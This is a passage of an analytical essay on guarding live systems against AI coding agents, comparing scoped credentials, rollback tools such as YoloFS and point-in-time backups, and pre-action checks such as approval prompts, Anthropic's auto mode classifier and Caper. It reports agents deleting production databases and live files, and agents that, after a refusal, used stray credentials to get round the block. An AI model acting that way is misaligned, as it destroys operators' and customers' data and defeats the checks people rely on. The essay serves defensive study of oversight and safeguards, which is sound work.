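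Even a refusal may not stop the agent. Madden gives a sample error for a database that has no migration from its current version to the requested one. The error includes the commands to plan and run the missing migration, a remedy he describes as safe for both development and production. An agent that still hasn't realised it is connected to production could follow those commands and make the staging change there. Prisma would label the dropped column as destructive in the plan, so a reviewer or an automated release check could catch it, but only if the plan goes through one.

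To check a database's identity, a tool has to compare something that differs between staging and production. The environment name that Rails stores in a table works better for this than Prisma's marker, because it differs even when the two databases have the same structure. A unique identifier would be better still, because it would also distinguish one staging database from another. If the comparison were built into the tool, an agent using that tool couldn't skip it.

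Two details determine whether such a check works. If a team creates staging by copying production, the copy includes any identifier stored in the data, so the team has to replace it there. An identifier issued by the hosting provider avoids this problem because it isn't part of the data. The expected identifier must also come from a different place than the address. If one wrong settings file supplies both, the two will match and the tool will proceed.

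### Effort, stray credentials and raw keys

The most common objection is that scoping takes effort. Somebody has to find out what each task needs, issue a separate credential for it, and revise the credential when the task changes. If the scope is too narrow, it interrupts legitimate work, and people respond by issuing a broader credential, which they then have little reason to replace with a narrow one. For example, 0xsikipon could automate renaming a volume only with a workspace or account token, which can do far more than rename volumes.

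Providers can spare customers much of this effort, because they decide which token a hurried customer gets by default. Abdelwahab says Railway will reconsider how it presents the choice. Customers who need limits on particular operations won't be helped until Railway offers such limits. For teams that run the same job repeatedly, setting up a narrow credential is mostly one-time work, whereas approving each action takes effort in every session. A team could run the job once on a disposable copy, record which operations it used, and grant only those.

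Stray credentials are a more serious problem. An operator can correctly limit an agent's token to read-only access and still leave an account token in a nearby folder. A refusal can prompt the agent to use such a credential, as in the PocketOS case and the experiments by Kaya and colleagues. After blocking a call, Progent returns a standard error message with instructions to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. This is useful when the agent has legitimate alternatives. Where there may be stray credentials, it would be safer to use Progent's options to end the run or ask the user.

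On this view, least privilege has to cover every credential the agent could find, including those nobody meant to give it. In its advice on securing production, Railway says that a leaked token is only as dangerous as its scope. If every token on the PocketOS developer's machine had been limited to staging, the agent would have found none that worked on production. Expiry also helps, since a one-hour limit makes most forgotten tokens useless. But Railway's authentication guide recommends that coding agents use the company's command-line program, which keeps a login session on the user's machine and renews the credentials as needed when it connects to the MCP server. That removes the need for a long-lived token in a project file, though a process that can read the session may be able to do much of what the user can.

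Madden concedes that a process holding the password to a production database can bypass Prisma by opening its own connection, and can then run any command. Prisma 8 can detect some of these changes afterwards, because a database whose structure has changed outside Prisma no longer matches its recorded signature. But detection doesn't restore the data, and it may not catch a command that only deletes rows, since that can leave the structure unchanged.

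Two remedies put the check where the agent can't avoid it. The first is to give the agent a database account without the dangerous rights, so that the database server enforces the limit on every connection. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner or an administrator can drop it, so the agent can use an account that owns nothing in production. The second is to keep the database password from the agent. Madden announced a Migration Runner for databases hosted by Prisma, which would accept migration requests and run them remotely after trying them on a copy or taking a backup. The agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations. As of July 2026 the service had not yet launched, and a harmful migration requested through it could still drop a column.

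Some tasks, such as removing old test databases, require the right to delete. The operator can restrict that right to resources the agent itself created, provided the agent can't alter the record of who created what. Repairs to live systems rarely require deletion. If Kiro's role had allowed it to change the environment but not delete it, Kiro would have had to attempt a smaller repair or ask an engineer.

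## The view that every action should be reversible

An operator who limits an agent's permissions has to predict what the agent might get wrong. People who favour rollback doubt that anyone can do this well enough. They would rather let the agent work freely in a system where somebody can reverse whatever it does, and judge its actions by their results.

Sometimes nobody could predict the damage from reading a command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If one of the program's libraries is malicious, the build also runs an attacker's script, which might change the user's settings files. A person asked to approve the command sees two harmless-looking words, but afterwards anyone can compare the files with their earlier state and see what changed.

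Rollback also works regardless of what the agent believed. If an agent deletes production data because it thinks it is in staging, a production backup restores the data just as it would after a typing error. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's design rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

But rollback works only if someone has set it up for the resource the agent damages, and labels can mislead that person too. A team might back up production every night but never back up staging. If its live data is in a database labelled "development", as one Replit user reported, the backup job will skip it.

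### What each technique can recover

A snapshot records the state of a disk or folder at one moment. Many systems make snapshots by copy-on-write, the method also used for database branches. It stores new blocks only for data that changes, so taking a snapshot is almost instant. But the snapshot and the original share unchanged blocks, so a disk failure destroys both.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose an agent deletes rows inside a transaction, expecting to delete 40, and the database reports 1.9 million deletions. The agent can still cancel them until it commits the transaction.

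Soft delete hides a resource and keeps its data for a set period. It covers deletion only, so if an agent overwrites every row in a database, soft delete cannot restore the old rows because the volume was never deleted.

A backup is a copy kept apart from the original. Point-in-time recovery adds a log of every later change, so a team can restore a database to its state just before a mistake.

| Technique | Can it recover rows an agent overwrote? | A volume an agent deleted? | Data from a failed disk? |
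|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Yes, until the commit | No | No |
| Snapshot on the same disk | Yes, as of the last snapshot | Only if the snapshots outlive the volume | No |
| Soft delete of volumes | No | Yes, within the set period | No |
| Mirrored disks | No | No | Yes |
| Point-in-time recovery | Yes, to a chosen moment | Only if the copy and log are stored elsewhere | Only if the copy and log are stored elsewhere |
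| Backup in a separate account, on other hardware | Yes, as of the last backup | Yes | Yes |

A backup doesn't protect against a call that also deletes the backup. Railway's *Backups* documentation page still has the warning Crane cited about wiped volumes losing their backups. Upsun, a competitor, writes that PocketOS lost its volume-level backups because Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. In both accounts, a single request took away the database and every copy the customer could see.

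Separate storage isn't enough if the agent's credentials work there too. If a nightly job uploads copies with a key from the agent's runtime, the agent may be able to use that key to delete or overwrite last week's copy. It is safer for a second account to read from production and store the copies, using a credential that the agent never holds. Some storage services can also block deletion of a file before a fixed date, even by an administrator.

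For production databases, Railway recommends combining volume backups, point-in-time recovery and logical dumps. A logical dump is a file containing the database's structure and contents, which the customer can keep anywhere. Railway restores volume backups only into the same project and environment, so a customer who lost the whole project would presumably need the dump.

Even a well-separated backup lacks any changes made after it was taken. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days. A customer who relies on daily backups alone can lose up to a day's work. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup still in storage contains the corruption. A customer who had also chosen the weekly schedule would have a clean copy, but it could date from a week before the damage. Restoring it leaves the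 old volume in the project, unattached, so somebody could still recover newer records by hand.

Telling the agent to make a backup first is a sensible precaution, but Railway limits manual backups to 50% of the volume's total size, so the agent might not be able to back up a volume that is more than half full.

### A failed backup in Sweden

In October 2026, the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition, disappeared from a server weeks before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edit. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that the cause was human error and that no AI was involved.

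In an earlier account, Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blames human factors and a failed backup system but doesn't entirely rule out AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. The agent's role is therefore disputed, and this case shouldn't count as a confirmed agent deletion.

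The failed backup matters more, because without a working one the company would have lost the edit no matter who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the series can still go out, but the team has to re-edit it and TV4 has moved the launch from 22 November to some time in 2027. Digital Trends expects the work to involve hundreds of people. None of the reports explains how the backup failed or whether anybody had tried restoring from it. Tom's Hardware adds that redundant disks (RAID) protect against a broken drive but not against an accidental deletion, which the disks carry out like any other change.

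A team can test its backup by restoring it to a spare machine and checking for yesterday's work. Railway describes logical dumps as the backup layer that customers can test cheaply.

### Two ways to delete a Railway volume

Until late April 2026, Railway's 48-hour delay applied only to volumes deleted in the dashboard, and Railway emailed a link to restore them. Deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

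A customer ran into this difference eleven days before PocketOS did. On 13 April, antjanlaban was trying to repair a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The fix was to remove one of them, and at about 20:40 UTC antjanlaban used a volumeDelete request to remove the one with the production data.

A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as documented for the API, but didn't mention the off-site disaster copies that Abdelwahab later described. It's unclear from the thread whether the customer got the data back, because Railway's system closed it as "solved" after a period of inactivity. Nobody in the thread mentioned an AI agent. A person with a reasonable plan and the wrong identifier could lose a production database in one request, and Railway knew this at least eleven days before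 an agent did the same.

Railway extended the delay to the API within a week of the PocketOS deletion. Tom's Hardware covered the change in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway gave the agent incident as the reason in its *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May.

The delay would have spared both customers a panic, but a delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion and knows how to reverse it. In July, a customer accidentally deleted a development volume and found it still listed, with a date for its final deletion. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes how the customer tried to attach the volume to a service. Railway's command-line program reported success, but the files remained inaccessible, and the customer lost the data. Railway's support bot explained that a soft-deleted volume is effectively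 frozen. The correct way to recover it is through the link that Railway emails to the workspace's admins.

A developer who isn't an admin therefore depends on an admin reading the email in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, as happened at PocketOS, the deletion becomes final on Sunday afternoon. The application also stays down until somebody restores the volume.

### Undoing only the commands that fail

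For files on the agent's own machine, rollback can be automatic. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, proposes treating each command as a transaction. The system runs read-only commands such as `ls` directly, blocks those on a list of destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`, and treats any other command that changes files as uncertain.

Before running an uncertain command, the system copies the project folder. It then runs the command and checks the exit code, a number every program returns when it finishes. Zero conventionally means success. The system discards the copy if the code is zero and restores it otherwise.

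Rolling back failed commands protects well against an installation that breaks off halfway and leaves the project unusable, but poorly against destructive actions, because most of them succeed. A deployment script that deletes the source code and finishes normally returns zero, so the system would accept the deletion and then discard the only remaining copy. The paper's formal guarantee is that a failed command leaves the state unchanged, which doesn't cover harmful commands that succeed.

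Yan tested the prototype on ten scenarios, five ordinary and five adversarial, in a project of about 250 MB. The system correctly handled all 80 attempts, 20 each of read-only commands, blocked commands, commands that failed, and valid changes. But the blocked commands came from the block list, so that result shows only that the list worked on its own entries. The study had no category for harmful commands that return exit code zero. The model, Minimind-MoE, has roughly 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents, so the tests don't show how a commercial agent would behave inside the system.

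The overhead Yan reports, 14.5% or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, is also wrong, or at least unexplained. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 1.82 seconds, or 39%. For 1.82 seconds to be 14.5%, the installation would have to take about 12.6 seconds.

How the delay grows with project size matters more than the percentage. Most of the delay comes from copying the folder, so at the same speed a 10 GB project would add about 73 seconds to every uncertain command. Yan notes that the test machine's storage supports faster snapshots, which the prototype didn't use.

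### Holding file changes for review

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the ordinary filesystem. Rather than relying on exit codes, it keeps every file change separate from the real files until the user accepts it. A companion program runs each of the agent's commands so that the command can access files only through YoloFS. Neither `rm` nor a Python script that deletes files can bypass it, whereas a command filter would have to recognise both.

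Three structures keep track of the held changes. A file store contains new and changed files, each named only by number. An override tree records, for each affected path, whether the agent should see a file from the store, something elsewhere on the real disk, or nothing. For any path not in the tree, the agent sees what is on the real disk. The session journal lists each change to the tree in order.

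Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six operations on a folder called `a/` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| The agent's operation | What YoloFS does | Added to the journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empties `a/x` | Creates held file 1, which is empty, and points `a/x` to it | `a/x` is now held file 1 |
| 2. Writes to `a/x` | Writes into held file 1 | Nothing |
| 3. Deletes `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent | Deletion of `a/y` |
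| 4. Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to held file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent | The rename |
| 5. Creates the folder `c/` | Creates held item 2, an empty folder | `c/` is now held item 2 |
| 6. Moves `a/` to `c/b/` | Points `c/b/` to the real `a/` and marks `a/` as absent | The move |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b/` containing `y`, with the new text, and `z`. On the real disk, `a/` still contains all three original files. Step 6 copies nothing, however large the folder is, because the tree only has to record where the contents are. OverlayFS, a layered filesystem in Linux, would have to copy a file's contents to rename it.

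For the review, the companion program replays the journal and reports the net result: `a/` has become `c/b/`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The user can commit the changes, abort the session or leave the changes for later. The agent can't commit or abort. Aborting clears the tree, the store and the journal. Committing applies the changes to the real disk. YoloFS preserves the originals only until then, so a user who commits by mistake needs a backup.

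YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command writes to a held file from before the marker, YoloFS copies the file first. The agent gets a list of what its last command created, changed or deleted, and it can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. Going back doesn't erase the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see them in the review.

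Rollback cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has rules for each path, which can allow access, refuse it, permit only reading, or prompt the user. By default, the user gets a prompt before a command accesses the home directory. In the `cargo build` example, the attacker's script would stop when it tried to read the login key, and the user would see a prompt about that file, not the build. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. Only the user can change the rules.

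Programmers can already undo many agent mistakes easily with git. But git tracks only chosen files within a project, and it keeps its history in an ordinary local folder that the agent can delete. The history can then be lost along with the files, like a backup stored with the volume it protects.

### How YoloFS performed

The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage. In one, a tool that should check code for errors deletes source files. The tasks vary in how hard the damage is to detect. In three, the agent could find it by reading a single script. Three use a build file that calls another script, two use longer chains, and three use compiled programs without source code. The researchers did not warn the agents to look for destructive changes.

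In eight tasks, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with YoloFS, noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot. In one of them, a packaging command deleted the source folder, and the agent went back immediately, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

It accepted the damage in the other three.

- A deployment script copied the source code into a folder called `staging/` and deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion and took it for normal deployment behaviour.
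- An installation script overwrote two settings files with production defaults, which Claude called "safe and expected".
- A compiled program that was supposed to fix the configuration reset it. Claude read the new files and decided that they were the fixes.

In these cases the damage looked like part of the job. YoloFS still held the changes, so the user could have rejected them.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. Copilot had the same totals but asked about a different task. Gemini failed nine tasks and didn't manage to run the command in the other two. Codex asked to run commands outside its sandbox, but its request showed the command without the hidden effect, so the researchers counted this as neither success nor failure.

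Eight out of 11 is an encouraging result from a small test. The researchers kept each project to between 10 and 41 lines of code, partly to make unexpected effects easier for the agents to detect. A deleted file is easy to notice in a project that small, but might not be in a list of 400 files changed by a real build. The real files survived in all 11 tasks by design, since nobody had committed anything yet. The test didn't include human review of the three changes Claude accepted, so it can't show how many people would have rejected them.

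A second test measured how much YoloFS interferes with routine work. It had 112 tasks, each a single operation, such as copying or deleting, on files inside the project, outside it, or reached through a link.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

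YoloFS cut interruptions by more than half compared with Claude Code, but only matched Codex. The researchers counted an interruption whenever the agent couldn't continue without the user, so the count excludes the user's review at the end. That review could take longer than answering all the prompts it replaces, and users who habitually approve every prompt may also commit every change.

Speed is a weak objection. Reading and writing a large held file was within about 2% of the ordinary Linux filesystem's speed, and adding snapshots didn't slow normal operations. In a longer test that involved applying and building a series of changes to the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

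### What rollback cannot undo

YoloFS covers files, and Zhong and colleagues leave databases and remote services to other tools. It would not have stopped the PocketOS request, although a rule on the file containing the token might have triggered a permission prompt first.

Rolling back only the files can make things worse. Suppose an agent uses Terraform to create ten cloud servers, and the user then aborts the session. The rollback deletes the new state file, but the servers keep running and Terraform no longer has a record of them. This is close to the situation that led to Grigorev's loss.

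Yan acknowledges the same limit: restoring files cannot "un-send" an HTTP request. Yan proposes compensating transactions, new actions that counteract earlier ones, but leaves them for future work. A saga is a sequence of steps that each have such a counterpart. If a later step fails, the system runs the counterparts in reverse order. For example, if an agent rents a server, charges a customer's card and sends a confirmation, then finds that the order is invalid, it would send a correction, refund the charge and shut down the server.

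Compensating for an action only roughly offsets it, and other people may have acted in between. A customer who gets a second email has still read the first. A refund may take days and leave a fee, and the hours of server time still cost money. By the time PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, real systems had already installed it. Revoking a leaked token stops further use of it but doesn't retrieve data that somebody has already copied. PocketOS's restored database couldn't help the car-rental customers who had already turned up and found no booking.

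Some actions can't be reversed by any other action. Creating a database doesn't compensate for deleting one, because the new database is empty. Nor can any action recover work done between the last snapshot and the deletion, unless someone saved it elsewhere.

The most awkward difficulty is that undoing the creation of something means deleting it. In Yan's own example, the system should terminate a rented Amazon server after a failed check. To do this automatically, the system needs permission to delete servers and a correct record of which ones the agent created. Grigorev's cleanup was a compensation of this kind, and it went wrong because the list of resources to remove by then included the live platform. For compensation to be safe, the system has to save each resource's identifier when the agent creates it, in a record that the agent can't replace, and delete only the resources in that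 record.

Zhong and colleagues suggest extending YoloFS's approach to other services by making changes reversible where possible and putting a gate before the irreversible ones. An outgoing email could wait in a queue until the rest of the task succeeds, and a payment could wait for a person's approval.

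## The view that each action should be checked before it runs

Some actions cannot be undone, so supporters of prior checks want a person or a program to judge each risky action before the agent takes it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, cites a recommendation by Shavit and co-authors that a human approve consequential or irreversible actions.

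Checking each action also lets a reviewer consider what the user asked for. Deleting a build folder is appropriate if the user wanted a clean rebuild, but not if they wanted a spelling correction. A fixed permission to delete allows it in both cases, while a reviewer who knows the request can distinguish between them.

The harness or the receiving service has to enforce the check, because an agent can ignore a prompt instruction to ask first. Even then, the check is limited by the information the checker receives, which differs greatly between command filters, human reviewers and classifier models.

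### Rules on command text

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. It is fast, takes little compute and returns the same result for the same command every time. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and counted between 75 and about 150 built-in rules in each of four, ten in OpenCode and none in Cursor.

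Checking a command before it runs is difficult because its text doesn't reveal its effect. Many different commands can delete the same file, so a list of forbidden ones is never complete. One command can also do many different things, depending on the folder it runs in and the code it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to rebuild a program. A filter receives the same text in two projects, but the command deletes only files generated by the build in one, and deletes the source code and its history in the other because the build instructions differ.

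In 52 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter failed because it judged a command's text rather than its effect. In 77 reports, an agent used the shell to do something that the harness's rules barred the built-in tools from doing. Those rules apply only to tools that the harness implements, so they don't cover other programs run through the shell.

### The deletion through Windows junctions

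In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files while replacing an old test environment. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, and the eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the files for testing.

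The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder on the same computer, in this case to the developer's live files. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech account, adds that the agent wrote its own Python script to remove the mirror. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but the safeguard didn't cover junctions. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also deleted the local git repository's stored contents and history, leaving a list of 7,221 paths but no data to restore the files from.

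These accounts rest on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's first report, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, used the word "allegedly". The numbers are at least consistent with one another, and the mechanism is plausible.

If the post is accurate, the mirror was a mislabelled environment, because it was named as a test copy but had a path to live data. A check of the command's text would have shown a script cleaning up a test folder, which was part of the job. Even someone who opened the script would have seen a line that seemed to prevent this accident. A list of the files' real locations would have made the discrepancy obvious, as would the number of files, which was more than seven times the size of the mirror.

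A user on OpenAI's forum describes a similar problem in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. Codex issued a command to delete a small temporary folder, but it apparently deleted everything in the workspace. The command had passed through two command interpreters, and the user suspects that the folder's name was lost between them. If so, a reviewer could have read the command correctly and still approved something different from what ran.

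### Why people approve almost everything

A person can know things that a command doesn't show, such as that the "old" database still serves one important customer. But a harness that requires approval for every action can produce hundreds of prompts in a session, and people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In 80 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the user had switched to automatic approval.

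In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, when a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a chain of commands that checked that the file existed, edited it and then searched it. Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` and `cargo build` can be just as unclear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command line. More informative displays, such as a comparison of old and new text, usually accompany file edits.

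Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. Their settings are stronger evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

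*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from a model of reviewers who tire, that asking a person to approve actions more often can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. One checker sends 20 actions to a person for review, including eight of the harmful ones. The person has time to investigate and stops 90% of those eight, or about seven. Another checker sends all 1,000, and the tired reviewer stops 14% of the ten harmful ones, or one or two. These numbers are invented, except the 14%, which is close to what Anthropic measured.

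### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

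| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other cells can be calculated by subtraction. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

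The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The design also probably made people look less careful than they are at work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to lose. The post doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random. If it wasn't, the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between people who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

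A more important limit for mislabelled environments is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so a model that reads their text should do well. The experiment doesn't test an ordinary clean-up command that happens to be aimed at production.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a production database counting as a 7. Harm of 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

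This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the serious share would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Anthropic started making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

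### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the early version. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action in a slower second pass, reasoning before it answers. If the second pass also flags the action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

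The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. This fits the company's later finding that a monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's harmful actions after researchers removed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions.

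The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

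An outside test produced a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the early version with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%. This was partly because some actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of those that did.

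These rates come from different versions and definitions of a bad action, so they don't measure a trend. They suggest that a classifier misses more dangerous actions when the danger depends on something outside the text. It missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands and 70% of the actions whose danger depended on what a vague instruction meant.

Classifiers also block legitimate work. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study by Serdar and Mertayak in which models that misjudged an action were far more likely to hold up authorised work than to allow something unsafe. Stopping a harmless deletion in staging does little harm if the agent can try another way, but too many such refusals give users the same reason to turn the checks off as too many prompts do.

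### What a wrong label does to a checker

Anthropic lists, among the reasons an agent might do harm, the honest mistake of assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing. A classifier that reads only the request and the command can make the same mistake. If the user writes "clean up the staging database" and the agent sends a command to delete `vol-41`, the command seems to match the request whether `vol-41` is a test copy or the live system. Removing the agent's explanations doesn't help, because the misleading word, "staging", came from the user.

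Users can also tell the classifier which servers and services to trust. If someone lists a server as staging and it later starts to hold live data, that entry becomes another false label.

The classifier might still have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's rules block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did. But this rule would not apply to an agent that already has a working token, because it does not need to search.

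A checker needs facts about the target from a source other than the label. The table applies this to a request to delete `vol-41`, a live volume, during a staging task.

| Information the checker has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The command | Something will delete a volume |
| The command and the user's request | The deletion looks like part of the staging work |
| The hosting provider's record for `vol-41` | The volume belongs to production, so the request is a mistake |
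| Recent use of the volume | Customers added records a minute ago, so the data is live even if the provider's record says "staging" |
| What happens after deletion | If the backups go too, nobody can undo it |

A checker can decide most cases once it knows which resource the action will affect. In a study of 69 families of server-administration tasks, Ji and colleagues found that agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous, while cues about how much damage was possible had little effect. They tested agents, not checkers, but a checker also needs to know which database a command will delete, and a general warning that deletion is dangerous doesn't identify the database.

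An environment's contents and recent use matter when its stated identity is wrong. Any lookup of the environment's name would have misled the Replit user who found real customers' data under the heading "Development Database", but a count of rows changed in the past hour would have correctly indicated production use. Recent activity can also be misleading, because an automated test may write to a staging database every minute and an archive of irreplaceable records may go untouched for a year.

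The checker needs to be more certain about an action that can't be undone. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, letting a doubtful deletion through may cause only some downtime. If it doesn't, the checker should pass the decision to a person, along with the volume's identifier, the date it last changed and the state of its backups. A person who gets two such requests a week has time to investigate both.

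Anthropic has begun to give its classifier facts of this kind. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a git command that could discard unsaved work. Before a code upload, it receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by adding context about the environment. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberate, so the improvement might differ for honest mistakes. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an equivalent lookup for databases or storage volumes.

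Anthropic's classifier did worse on the company's set of unwanted actions when it was given extra information, namely the agent's messages and tool results. Information from a database can also include text written by an attacker. The harness can reduce both problems by looking up a few fixed facts, such as an identifier, a row count and a date, and passing only those to the classifier.

### Running the command before judging it

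Wu and colleagues built Caper, a checker that observes what a command does before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, turns off the network and runs the command inside the container while recording its system calls. It summarizes the record in a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. A separate model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

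To test it, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a checker that reads only the request and command can't distinguish the two.

| Checker | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE, text rules with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
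| Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, given the whole conversation but no report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also predicting the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Predicting the effects made it safer but no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Observing the effects removed nearly all the false alarms. The researchers wrote this benchmark themselves and ran each task once. The result for auto mode might differ with Anthropic's own classifier model.

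In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project "to the staging directory" by running a compiled tool. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote a source file. Caper's report showed the file shrinking from 29 bytes to 11, with a comment replacing the code. Caper blocked the command, and the agent copied the files to the staging folder itself.

Caper would have been much less useful to PocketOS. With the network off, a trial run shows a request to delete a remote volume only as an attempted connection to the hosting provider, whichever volume the request names. With the network on, the trial run would delete the volume, and restoring the container wouldn't bring it back. Restoring a snapshot also can't recover files outside it, so a trial of the junction script would have been safe only if the snapshot had included the live folder that the junctions pointed to.

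For remote services, the nearest equivalent is a preview from the service that lists what a request would delete. The approval should then cover only that list, which is how Prisma 8's `-y` flag already works. Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` with one list of resources in mind, but the command used a different one.

### Checking at the service

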